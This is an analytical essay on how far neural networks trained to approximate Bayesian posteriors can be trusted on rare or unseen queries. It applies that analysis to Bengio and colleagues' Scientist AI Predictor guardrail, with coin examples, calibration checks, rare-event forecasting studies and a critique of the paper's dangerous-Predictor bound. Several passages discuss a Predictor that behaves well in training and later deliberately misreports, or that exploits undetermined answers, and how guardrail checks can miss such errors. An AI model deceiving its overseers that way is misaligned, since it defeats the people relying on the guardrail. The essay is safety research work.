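Testing on fresh queries from π cannot distinguish these networks. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend checking calibration on new simulations, for example by testing whether 90 per cent intervals contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. They warn that passing does not guarantee that a network is correct. All three coin networks would pass this check on simulated sequences of up to 20 tosses.

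The construction does not show that real networks extrapolate badly. Gradient descent might reliably find something close to the formula network, and whether transformers do so on comparable tasks is an empirical question. If they do, the architecture and the training procedure explain it, since the unique optimum is equally compatible with the other two networks.

### Thinly covered queries

More often, training includes a kind of query but only rarely. Let A be a set of queries with training weight π(A). The excess loss on A is part of the total, so

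π(A) · (average of d over A) ≤ ε

average of d over A ≤ ε/π(A)

The average reaches this limit if all of the network's errors fall in A. A network with a total excess loss of 0.0001 nats is very close to perfect, but if A makes up one training query in a million, its average excess loss on A can be as large as 0.0001/0.000001 = 100 nats. If A makes up one query in a hundred, the average is at most 0.01 nats.

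The first limit excludes nothing for practical purposes, because an excess loss of 100 nats would mean giving a probability of about 4 × 10^−44 to something that was certain to happen. The second limit, 0.01 nats, is useful. It corresponds to an answer of about 43 or 57 per cent when the correct probability is 50 per cent. Pinsker's inequality, which converts a divergence into a difference in probability, implies that the average error on A is at most √(0.01/2), or about 7 percentage points, although a small probability can still be wrong by a large factor.

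The effect appears even within the coin network's training range. One training query in 441 has 20 heads in 20 flips, so an average excess of 0.0001 nats across all queries allows an excess of 0.044 nats on that one. The network could therefore give tails a probability of 0.8 per cent when the correct figure is 4.5 per cent.

These are worst cases, and a network's errors need not be concentrated on the queries that were rarest in training. Errors can still be very uneven. They were in the networks that Hülskamp and colleagues trained, although the inputs with the largest errors there were not especially rare. Ordinary testing is also a poor way to find errors on rare queries. If A makes up one query in a million, a test set of 100,000 fresh queries has a 90 per cent chance of containing none from A.

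A more general version compares the training query distribution π with the deployment query distribution λ. Let C be the largest value of the ratio λ(x, y)/π(x, y), that is, the largest factor by which any query is more common in use than in training. Then

E over λ of d = E over π of [ (λ/π) · d ] ≤ C · ε

If one user query in ten were a run of 20 heads in 20, the ratio for that query would be 44. If no other query had a higher ratio and the total excess in training were 0.0001 nats, the average excess in use would be at most 0.0044 nats. If λ gives positive probability to a query that π leaves out, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. If C is finite and the log loss falls to its minimum in training, the convergence that Bengio and colleagues assume for deployment queries would follow.

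The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues requires the training objective to be a weighted average of losses on individual queries, with a total weight of at least τ on the set of queries that the guardrail uses to estimate harm. Suppose τ is 0.01, the loss is the log loss and the total excess is 0.0001 nats. The average excess over the harm queries is then at most 0.01 nats. But this coverage floor applies only to the set as a whole. A group that makes up one harm query in ten thousand may have a training weight of 0.000001, and the limit on its average excess is again 100 nats.

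### Giving every query some weight

One reply is to choose a π that gives positive weight to every query. This works if the excess loss is exactly zero. With countably many queries, "almost everywhere" then means everywhere, and the straight-line and eleven-bias networks both have a higher loss than the formula network.

But training draws a finite number of examples. The earlier scheme picks a length of n tosses with probability 1/2^(n+1), so the chance of drawing a sequence of at least m tosses is 1/2^m. In a billion examples, about one will have 30 tosses or more, and the chance that any has 50 or more is below one in a million. Training on a billion examples is therefore much like training with a cut-off at about 30 tosses. Doubling the number of examples extends the range by about one toss.

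The ratio bound leads to a similar conclusion. For a user who asks only about sequences of 50 tosses, C is at least 2^51. To guarantee this user an average excess of at most 0.01 nats, the total excess would have to fall below about 4 × 10^−18 nats, which is smaller than the rounding error of standard double-precision arithmetic.

A different π could give long coin sequences much more weight. For questions in natural language, no choice of weights would be enough, because a run of N examples can include at most N different queries, and there are vastly more possible questions. Each appearance of a query also contributes only one simulated outcome, and assigning that outcome a probability of 1 gives the lowest loss on it. A good answer requires either many repetitions of the same query or generalization from other queries.

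In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor's error on each query goes to zero as training resources grow. This convergence is *pointwise*, so every query eventually gets an accurate answer, but some may need far more training than others, and the paper gives no rate. They also acknowledge that a network's immediate answers are "fast and intuitive, but potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution". To improve these answers, a second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help with the question, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over the statements' possible truth values. But the Predictor also supplies the probabilities of these statements, so the procedure is likely to help only if the Predictor answers the intermediate questions better than the original one, which is plausible when a strange question breaks down into familiar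 parts.

### Questions with impossible premises

The loss also fails to determine an answer when a question assumes something to which the model gives probability zero. A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(y | x) = P(x and y)/P(x)

If P(x) is zero, then P(x and y) is also zero, and the ratio P(x and y) / P(x) is undefined. Written without the division, the definition requires the network's answer q to satisfy q · P(x) = P(x and y). This becomes q · 0 = 0, which is true for every q.

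Bengio and colleagues conceded in their 2025 paper that inconsistent questions permit "any prediction to satisfy the training objective". They compared this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction, and saw it as a source of the "degrees of freedom" that a hidden process might exploit. They proposed asking only consistent questions and called inconsistent ones "avoidable special cases".

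To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, the same paper recommends asking about hypothetical worlds in which the system's answer has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. But if the hypothetical contradicts the system's training data, the question has no defined answer, so avoiding such questions takes some care.

The loss also doesn't constrain the network's answers to queries outside the support of π. A training weight of zero multiplies the loss on these queries, just as a probability of zero multiplies the network's answer in the earlier case, so every answer does equally well in both cases. The danger that the 2025 paper describes requires only that an answer can affect the world and that changing it doesn't change the training loss. By the paper's reasoning, queries outside the support of π carry that danger too.

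However, an unsupported query may still have a correct answer. After 200 heads in 200 tosses, the posterior probability of another head is 201/202, and a network that returns anything else is wrong. Training on such sequences would correct it. But if a coin lands on its edge, a model that allows only heads and tails has no posterior, and more training cannot create one. The system has to reject the query unless its designers change the model.

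The two problems coincide when the training program draws discrete datasets from the simulator without a cut-off, because the datasets outside the support of π are then exactly those with probability zero under the model. The problems differ when the designers limit the length of the sequences, as in the coin example, or choose the training questions separately.

Asking only consistent questions therefore does not solve the problem of unsupported queries. Checking a question for contradictions shows whether it has an answer, but not whether the network learned it. Contradictory questions are also unusual, whereas for a system that answers in natural language, nearly all consistent questions would be missing from the training sample.

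A network does not gain goals just because training leaves some of its answers undetermined. Its answers to queries outside the training distribution come from its architecture, its random starting weights and whatever it has learned from other queries. These answers would serve a goal only if they were wrong in a coordinated way, and LawZero's argument that such coordination is very rare does not depend on every query having a unique optimal answer. But the simpler argument, that a goal cannot influence the answers because the optimum is unique, does not apply to queries outside that distribution.

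### Errors in the posterior itself

Much of the published criticism of Bengio's proposals concerns a different kind of error. The difference between a network's answer Q and the truth has two parts:

Q − truth = (Q − Pₙ) + (Pₙ − truth)

The *network error*, Q − Pₙ, is the network's distance from the exact posterior Pₙ. Training coverage affects only this error. The *posterior error*, Pₙ − truth, would remain even with exact Bayesian inference. Suppose a trick coin alternates between heads and tails. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, the exact posterior under the fixed-bias model gives the next toss a 1/2 probability of heads, and so would a perfect amortized network, although the outcome is certain.

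An exchange on the online forum LessWrong shows how the two kinds of error can be confused. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. In a discussion of the paper, one commenter wrote that the Bayesian part of Bengio's agenda "doesn't add much value". Another replied that coping better with unfamiliar situations is one of the main strengths of Bayesian methods. Training data often fit several patterns, this commenter argued, and an ordinary network may rely on just one. In one example, a network meant to distinguish types of tank learned to distinguish night from day. A Bayesian method should consider all the plausible patterns and so be less confident when their predictions differ.

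The sceptic asked why a Bayesian model would be reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and wrote, "There is also no guarantee of this (OOD)." The sceptic argued that reliability depends on the prior. With a prior like the one implicit in ordinary neural networks, the posterior would include many networks that had learned the same misleading pattern, so it would be about as uncertain as an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different starting points. The defender agreed that the two would behave very similarly in the limit, and denied having claimed that Bayesian methods solve the problem in practice.

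The sceptic is right that Bayes' rule provides no such guarantee. Suppose every photograph of one type of tank was taken by day and every photograph of the other type by night. The theories "the label depends on the tank" and "the label depends on the light" then fit the data equally well, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. If the prior favours the theory about light by 99 to 1, the exact posterior gives that theory a probability of 99 per cent. More compute and a wider range of training queries would only bring the network closer to that figure. But this is posterior error, which would affect an exact calculation as much as an amortized network. Removing it would require different data or a better prior.

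The discussion under *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a LessWrong post about Bengio's 2024 essay, comes closer to the problem of coverage. One commenter wrote that probabilistic inference with asymptotic guarantees "doesn't clearly get us much on its own", and later that Bayesian machine learning has "no guarantees about avoiding rare failures". Another asked where you "get the information that distinguishes" a confident and correct prediction on unfamiliar input from a confident and false one. The commenter was mainly worried about a network that behaves well in training and deliberately misreports later, but the question applies equally to honest mistakes. After 200 heads in a row, the formula network and the straight-line network are both confident and have identical training records, so the information that distinguishes them has to come from somewhere other than the training loss.

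Defenders in that discussion hoped that a full posterior would be more useful than a small ensemble because it would show how much weight to give an unlikely theory that predicts harm. An ensemble of ten networks cannot distinguish a theory with 1 per cent weight from one with 0.1 per cent. A sceptic answered that other problems would arise before this limit mattered. A theory that predicts harm whenever humans would be confused would also have some weight, so even safe actions would seem to carry a small risk. One participant recalled a 2021 experiment at DeepMind in which a Bayesian classifier on top of a large language model did no better than an ensemble. This is weak evidence because it is a recollection of one researcher's test on a few tasks.

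Some of the formal work addresses only the posterior's own error, not a network's error in approximating it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of harm under the unknown true theory by searching for theories that are both cautious and plausible. The bounds are calculated from posterior probabilities, so if a network supplies those probabilities and gets them wrong in an unfamiliar situation, the bounds may be wrong too.

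*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum post, objects that passive observation cannot identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions. If two causal models predict the same observations, every new observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds. Bengio and colleagues accept a simple case of this in the 2026 paper, whose framework cannot distinguish a model in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds from the reverse. A commenter replied to the post that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects. Records of past experiments would also help. Either way, a network with perfect coverage would only reproduce the posterior's uncertainty about causes.

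Comparing a network's answers with real outcomes measures the combined effect of the two kinds of error, which may partly cancel. Isolating the network error on a particular query requires computing the posterior for that query another way, for instance with a long MCMC run.

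## The case for trusting an answer only after checking it

Checking every amortized answer against a long MCMC run would waste the speed that made the network worth training. Many statisticians who use these networks therefore treat an amortized answer as provisional. They check it on the dataset at hand and switch to a slower method if the check fails. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, made this practice a step-by-step procedure and tried it on more than 34,000 datasets. They write that the same network may suit some real datasets and be "utterly untrustworthy" for others, so good average performance doesn't justify using a particular answer.

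### Why MCMC is the fallback

A single MCMC step shows why a converged run still returns the stated model's posterior on strange data, where an amortized network can drift from it. Suppose a coin has landed heads 200 times in 200 tosses, the prior is uniform, and the chain is at a bias of 0.98. The program proposes a move to 0.99 and compares the posterior weights of the two values:

(0.99/0.98)^200 ≈ 7.6

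In the simplest version of MCMC, the chain always accepts a move to a higher weight, and it would accept the reverse move with probability 1/7.6, or about 13 per cent. These numbers come from the model's likelihood for the actual tosses, so they are the same whether or not anyone has simulated such a sequence before. A network's answer, however, depends on parameters it learned from other sequences.

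MCMC can also fail, because its guarantee applies only to a chain that has run long enough, and some posteriors have narrow regions that chains rarely enter. But chains that start in different places should eventually give similar results, and analysts routinely test whether they do. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that amortized inference has no similar convergence diagnostics.

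### Simulation-based calibration

The standard check on a trained network is *simulation-based calibration*, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It works for any method that can sample from a posterior. For a network that infers a coin's bias, the analyst picks a true bias from the prior, simulates some tosses, and uses the network to draw nine samples from the posterior given those tosses. The analyst then counts how many of the nine are below the true bias.

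If the network's posterior is correct, the true bias and the nine draws come from the same distribution given the tosses. The true bias is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ordering, so over 1,000 repetitions each count from 0 to 9 should occur about 100 times. Too many 0s and 9s mean that the network's posteriors are too narrow on average. Too many middle counts mean they are too wide, and a pile-up at one end means they are systematically too high or too low. With MCMC this check requires hundreds of separate runs, but the network can do it in seconds.

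A network can pass this check without using the data at all. If it ignores the tosses and always returns the uniform prior, the true bias and the nine draws all come from the same distribution, so the true bias is equally likely to have any rank among them. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows how to catch this by ranking the likelihood of the data instead of the parameter. The true bias usually makes the observed tosses more likely than a random bias does, so this network's ranks would cluster at the high end. This version is harder to pass. In one example from *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which applies amortized inference to graphs, a network's parameter estimates closely matched those of MCMC, but only MCMC was well calibrated on the likelihood.

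The check also averages over all simulated datasets, so it can miss a failure on a few of them. Li and colleagues ran it on 200 simulated datasets. If a network fails on one dataset in 200 on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that the test would include no such dataset, and even if it did include one, a single odd rank would hardly show. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Talts and colleagues state that calibration offers no guarantee for any single observation.

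The check has a more basic limitation for unfamiliar data. Its test datasets come from the same simulator as the training datasets, so it never tests the network on anything the simulator doesn't produce. Modrák and colleagues write that the method "has no way to inform us" about a mismatch between the real process and the model.

Säilynoja and colleagues propose a version that starts from the real dataset. The analyst draws parameters from the network's posterior for that dataset, simulates a second dataset from each draw, and gives the network the real and simulated data together. The original draw should then have a uniformly distributed rank among the network's new draws. They tried this on networks for two models that combine human decisions with brain measurements, both of which had passed the ordinary check. On two real datasets, the first network had at most minor problems, but the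 second was badly miscalibrated both times for one parameter, the average time people take to encode what they see.

This stricter check tests only whether the network's answers are consistent with each other, so a network can pass it and still be inaccurate. For example, if the eleven-bias coin network reported draws of the bias, it would pass after 200 heads in 200 tosses, even though its prior is wrong.

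### From first draft to full sampling

Li and colleagues' procedure begins with simulated data. After training the network, the analyst runs simulation-based calibration and also compares the network's estimates with the true parameters. This comparison would expose a network that only returns the prior. If the results are poor, the analyst changes the training settings and retrains.

Each real dataset then goes through up to three steps. In the first step, the network produces 2,000 posterior draws, and a detection score measures how far the dataset lies from the centre of the simulated datasets. The analyst accepts the draws unless the dataset is farther from that centre than 95 per cent of the simulated datasets.

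Datasets that fail go on to importance sampling, which reweights the network's draws using the model's prior and likelihood. This works if the network's draws cover the correct posterior reasonably well. If a few draws carry most of the weight, a diagnostic rejects the result.

The last step is to run 2,048 short MCMC chains in parallel from starting points that the network supplies. In tests on 20 datasets with rejected draws from each of four problems, starting from those draws still shortened the chains' warm-up in two of the problems. The analyst accepts the result if chains from different starting points agree, and otherwise runs them longer, tries another sampler or revises the model.

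Li and colleagues tested the procedure on four problems. For a model of extreme values, they simulated datasets from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, so that many would be unlike the training data. For a regression with yes-or-no outcomes, they drew the test data from the training distribution. The other two problems used real data, from perception experiments on mice and from an online test of implicit associations. The table gives the share of datasets accepted at each step and the total time including training.

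| Problem | Datasets | Network's draws | Reweighting | MCMC | Unresolved | Time (minutes) | Estimated time for MCMC on all (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no regression | 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 659 | 11,594 |

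Of the 34,526 datasets, 89 per cent needed only the network's own draws, and 183 (0.5 per cent) had no accepted answer after all three steps. The work took about 12 hours, compared with an estimated 10 days for MCMC alone. The time saving was smallest for the extreme-value model, where nearly half of the datasets failed the first check. In the regression problem, almost all of the 4.8 per cent that failed this check were probably false alarms, since a 5 per cent threshold flags about that share of data from the training distribution.

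The first check decides most cases, but it is the weakest because it measures how unusual a dataset is, not how accurate the answer is. Li and colleagues compared a sample of the accepted answers with long reference runs. Most of the network's accepted draws were good, though less accurate than the results of the later steps, and some datasets close to the simulations still got poor answers. When accuracy is critical, they recommend reweighting every answer, whatever the detection score. In the human-decision problem, reweighting 1,502 datasets took 47 minutes. At that rate, reweighting the other 13,498 would add about 7 hours to an 11-hour job, plus the time for any that then needed MCMC. Running MCMC on every dataset would take eight days.

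### What checking requires

Reweighting and MCMC both need a likelihood that the analyst can calculate, but many scientists use amortized inference because they have only a simulator. They can still use detection scores and calibration checks, but they lose a fallback that is independent of the network. Using a trained network for part of the MCMC calculation does not fully restore that independence. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) describes a method that uses a network in this way without a later correction, and acknowledges that the network's errors can bias the result no matter how long the chains run.

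The slower method also has to finish in time. In the human-decision problem, MCMC took nearly a minute for each dataset it resolved. If a guardrail handled a hundred million queries a day and a check flagged 5 per cent of them, a slower method that took a minute per query would need about 3,500 machines running continuously. That would be expensive but possible for a large company, if a slower method exists.

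Answers to open-ended questions in natural language mostly can't be checked with MCMC. To run it on whether a new chemical process could cause a disaster, someone would have to write down the relevant theories and calculate how probable each one makes all the recorded evidence. In the Scientist AI proposal, neural networks would estimate these quantities, and any extra computation through the Explainer would still rely on the Predictor's probabilities. Agreement between the Predictor's answers would show only that they are consistent with each other, as the eleven-bias network's answers also are.

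Answers to some questions posed in words can be checked independently. A computer can verify a proof or run a program, and a forecast about next month can be compared with what happens. But these tests apply to questions whose answers are fairly easy to obtain, and waiting to see whether a predicted catastrophe happens would make the check too late to be useful.

Another check, which needs no reference answer, is to compare networks trained separately. Hülskamp and colleagues did this with several prior-fitted networks and measured how much their predictions differed. They show that the networks' average error equals the error of their combined prediction plus a term that is zero only if they all agree. Disagreement reveals only the second part. Designers would therefore know that something was wrong if one network put the risk of an action at 0.1 per cent and another at 40 per cent, but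 not if both gave 0.1 per cent and the correct figure was 20 per cent. Hülskamp and colleagues expect disagreement to grow on tasks outside the prior, because training does not constrain the networks there. That is plausible, but networks with the same architecture may also extrapolate in the same wrong way.

When both the network and the fallback fail, the user needs a safe default. A scientist can leave a dataset out of the analysis, and a guardrail can block the action. A safe default is the one requirement a language system can readily meet, although blocking is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Blocking also becomes disruptive without a slower method to clear false alarms, since the guardrail in the example would have to block five million queries a day. A safe default does not protect against a wrong answer that passes the check.

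### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about where questions about catastrophes fall in the training distribution. Bengio and colleagues would reserve a share of training for questions about harm, and part of the dispute is whether the most important questions about catastrophes would still be extremely rare within that share.

LawZero expects networks to learn principles that carry over to new situations, while the coverage argument leaves open whether they will. Experiments on unfamiliar tasks and new combinations can provide evidence on whether they do.

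Even if generalization is limited, designers might be able to make up for it by choosing the training queries well. For natural language, this depends on whether training on well-chosen questions improves answers to the many questions left out of training.

Those who would check every answer care most about whether failures can be detected and repaired at the time of the query. A network that generalizes unreliably may still be useful if a check reliably flags its bad answers and a better method is available. If bad answers look like good ones, or someone has constructed the query to make them look that way, safety depends on the network getting the answer right the first time.

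## Whether questions about catastrophes are thinly covered in training

Historical records contain few catastrophes, and some possible kinds have never happened. Weather researchers call an extreme event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the historical record, as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* explains. A network trained on such a record has no direct example of the event, and researchers have few cases for testing its forecasts.

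A guardrail's questions are also about what would happen if the system intervened, for example by releasing a particular answer or running a particular command. Often nobody has taken the same action before. Even when somebody has, we can observe only one outcome. After a vaccination campaign, for instance, nobody can observe the epidemic that would have followed without it. New technology also raises questions that no earlier dataset could cover. Records that end in 1930 include nothing about nuclear reactor accidents, although they include some relevant physics.

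The mismatch is worse when people choose what to ask about. An engineer has little reason to ask about the risks of a routine operation and is more likely to ask when something looks odd, so the deployment distribution λ gives unusual cases more weight than the training distribution π does. This matters less for a guardrail that checks every action automatically, since most actions are routine, but its most consequential decisions would still tend to be about unusual actions.

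### Sampling in proportion to probability

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed filling such gaps with examples simulated by the world model. But if the world model generates scenarios in proportion to their probability, a one-in-a-million disaster will appear about once in a million simulations. Weather forecasters face a mild version of this problem because they represent uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of simulated futures. A 50-member ensemble misses an event with a 1 per cent chance about 60 per cent of the time. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network fast enough to produce 1,000 members, which capture rare events better.

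For much smaller probabilities, statisticians change the sampling method. To estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10 per cent of its value, direct simulation needs about 100 occurrences, or 100 million runs. *Splitting* breaks the probability into a product of larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to language models. Suppose the disaster requires six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. The program starts many new runs from states that have reached the first stage, then from states that have reached the second, and so on. In the ideal case of independent runs, 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, give the same precision. *Importance sampling* instead draws from a distorted distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the distortion. According to *Prioritizing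 Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), this estimates a language model's chance of a harmful output more efficiently than direct sampling.

These methods work best when someone knows which event to look for. Splitting needs a score that rises as the event gets closer, such as the water level for a flood. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would make it turn west like Hurricane Sandy. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal had a target and a good weather model, but designers may have neither for a disaster that depends on a technology nobody has built.

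In their 2026 Predictor paper, Bengio and colleagues require a minimum training weight for safety queries, but it applies only to the set as a whole, so questions about catastrophes can still be thinly covered. The set includes every query whose released answer could change the probability of harm, so it is enormous if the designers define harm broadly.

### An underestimate that barely changes the loss

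Suppose a guardrail has to judge whether a new way of cooling a chemical plant will cause a fatal explosion. The correct posterior probability is 5 per cent, and the network reports 0.1 per cent. The excess log loss is

0.05 · log(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 · log(0.95/0.999) ≈ 0.196 − 0.048 = 0.148 nats

If queries of this kind have a training weight of 0.000001, the error adds about 0.00000015 nats to the total loss. A network with a total excess loss of 0.0001 nats could make errors of this size on more than 600 such groups of queries.

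The error matters much more to the guardrail, which would allow an action it should block if its threshold were 1 per cent. The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses a slightly different rule, which compares the log odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log odds if it withholds the answer. If withholding carries a 0.1 per cent risk, the correct increase in log odds is 3.96, but the network's estimate is zero.

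The log loss also penalizes underestimates of small probabilities relatively lightly. If the correct probability is 1 per cent, reporting 10 per cent adds 0.071 nats to the expected loss, while reporting 0.1 per cent adds only 0.014. For a guardrail, underestimates are usually worse, because they can let a disaster through, whereas overestimates cause false alarms. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* recommends that tests of rare-event estimates allow different penalties for the two errors. The expected log loss is still lowest at the correct answer, but a network with limited capacity may reduce the more heavily penalized overestimates first.

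A group with a weight of one in a million can still appear often enough in training for a network to learn from it. In a billion training queries, the group would appear about 1,000 times, and about 50 of those cases would end in harm, compared with about one if the correct rate of harm were 0.1 per cent. That is ample evidence for a network that can learn from the 1,000 cases together. At a weight of one in a trillion, the group would probably never appear, and the answer would depend entirely on what the network had learned from other queries.

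*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment, because people use language models on a large scale.

### How well networks forecast rare events

The loss permits large underestimates, but it takes experiments to show whether trained networks make them. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models on simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused each simulation, gave the models a written report on its state, and asked about future events. Then they replayed the simulation 1,000 times with different random seeds to measure how often each event occurred. These models were not trained to approximate a stated posterior, but they answer open-ended questions, as the Scientist AI would.

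The models erred towards caution on rare events, overestimating their probability. In a city simulator, 940 questions concerned events that happened in at most 5 per cent of replays. The average true probability was 1.5 per cent, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. More capable models overestimated less. Part of the error comes from selecting questions for their low true probability. A forecaster who sees only a summary cannot identify every unlikely event, so even sensible forecasts will tend to be too high on these questions. The most dangerous cases for a guardrail are those in which harm appears less likely than it is.

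When Lee and colleagues asked for quantities instead, the models' upper estimates were too low. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time. They exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56 per cent of the time in a strategy game at a horizon of 150 turns, and 82 per cent of the time on historical US measles records at 20 weeks. A model might therefore overestimate the chance of a disaster named in the question, but underestimate how far an ordinary process, such as an epidemic, could grow.

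The benchmark also included interventions, which can be scored in a simulation. The models forecast new infections in a simulated epidemic after 25, 50 or 90 per cent of the population was vaccinated. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. This is only weak evidence about untried interventions, because vaccination is a familiar one. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations applied to the same report, so most were not making full use of the information they had.

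Weather forecasting networks, which learn from numerical data, provide a larger test. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested them on heat, cold and wind that broke the local record for the calendar month in the networks' 1979–2017 training data. The networks were usually more accurate than a leading physics-based model overall, but less accurate on these record-breaking events. They underestimated record heat in nearly every region and season, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the heat exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit.

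Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute this interpretation. The networks in the earlier study gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, so their best answer was the average of the possible outcomes. An average is less extreme than the outcomes it summarizes, so such training should produce muted forecasts of extremes. Wessel and colleagues tested two networks that produce ensembles. In 2022, between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the better of the two networks. That network also predicted almost the right number of records, whereas records occurred 48 per cent more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted.

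This is good evidence that networks with a suitable loss can give reliable probabilities for locally unprecedented events. But a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the network may have been trained on similar conditions elsewhere. Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 seems to be an example. Zhang and colleagues note that one network predicted it well, possibly because storms in other regions had followed similar patterns. Global training data also includes severe cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three ensemble networks on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two in operational use had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than globally.

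The result was different when researchers removed the strongest cyclones from the training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that the network could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class. Together, these studies suggest that networks are much better at transferring a known kind of extreme to a new place than at extending a pattern beyond anything they have seen. A question about a familiar accident in a new factory resembles the London heat record, while one about a new kind of weapon may be closer to the missing Category 5 storms.

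### The argument that serious harm needs many coordinated errors

Theorem 5.26 of the Predictor paper addresses this concern without requiring every answer to be accurate. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if answering queries raises the log odds of a fixed harmful event H by more than a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues measure this increase under the exact posterior Pₙ, comparing a situation in which the system answers queries behind its guardrail with one in which it never answers.

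Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of examples, so it produces a probability distribution over Predictors. Write ν₀ for this distribution at initialization and νₜ for the distribution after t steps. The authors divide the range of the training loss into narrow intervals called *loss bands*. All Predictors in a band have nearly the same loss. Two quantities then enter the theorem:

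- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization.
- C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can raise that fraction within a band.

With D for the set of dangerous Predictors and B for a band, the proof is

νₜ(D) = Σ νₜ(D | B) · νₜ(B) ≤ Σ C_bad · ν₀(D | B) · νₜ(B) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The last step holds because the weights νₜ(B) add up to one. Training can move Predictors into lower bands, as it should. If R_shell were 10^−12 and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion at every training step.

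The theorem does not give values for C_bad or R_shell, so the paper argues separately that both are small. It argues that C_bad is small because the training objective does not reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so training has no direct signal that leads towards the dangerous Predictors. It argues that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many errors in a particular pattern.

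Their example is a chatbot that offers mental-health support, with the Predictor as its guardrail. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 harmful replies to each, and that the guardrail would have to misjudge every one as safe. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

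The paper calls this an "unstructured independence heuristic" and states that the 1 per cent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

An appendix gives a geometric version, which treats the errors on a million queries as the coordinates of a random point on a sphere. On average, any fixed set of 10,000 queries has 1 per cent of the total squared error. By the appendix's formula, the probability that the set has 10 per cent of the total is less than 10^−31,000. If harm requires that much concentration, hardly any Predictors with a given loss would be dangerous. This is a serious argument against the fear that training will happen to produce a Predictor that carries out a long, consistent deception.

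### When errors have a common cause

A network uses shared internal representations to judge 10,000 chatbot replies, so a gap in one representation can affect every judgement that depends on it. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand never learns that gradual psychological pressure is harmful. Then at least that fraction of Predictors would miss all 10,000 harmful replies, and adding more replies or users would not reduce it.

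Errors can easily share a direction, as they did in the weather networks, which underestimated record heat across regions and seasons. Zhang and colleagues also found that the separately trained networks tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. Wessel and colleagues may be right that squared-error training explains the muted forecasts, but a single cause would still have produced many errors in the same direction, with no goal behind them.

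A guardrail could acquire a similar bias. If nearly all the actions in its training data are harmless, a network can get a low loss by assigning a low risk to any unfamiliar action. If most low-loss networks have this bias, and it is enough to make them dangerous, R_shell is large. If training makes the bias much more common than it was at initialization among networks with the same loss, C_bad is large. Both are possible even if training does not reward causing harm. The theorem would still be true, but its bound might exceed one and so exclude nothing.

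Thin coverage also weakens the geometric argument. Bengio and colleagues expect broad errors to move a Predictor into a different loss band, but an error that adds 0.00000015 nats will usually leave it in the same one. When the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, the error on a query with a millionth of the usual weight can be a thousand times as large and add the same amount to the loss. The appendix warns that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, along which the loss hardly changes, and errors on thinly covered queries lie in such directions.

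One wrong answer, such as approval of an irreversible action, may also be enough to cause some harms. The paper's argument covers only harms that are unlikely to follow from one mistaken prediction, unless the mistake is very large. For other harms, the independence heuristic gives the opposite result. If any one of 1,000 independent errors would be enough, and each has a 1 per cent chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99 per cent.

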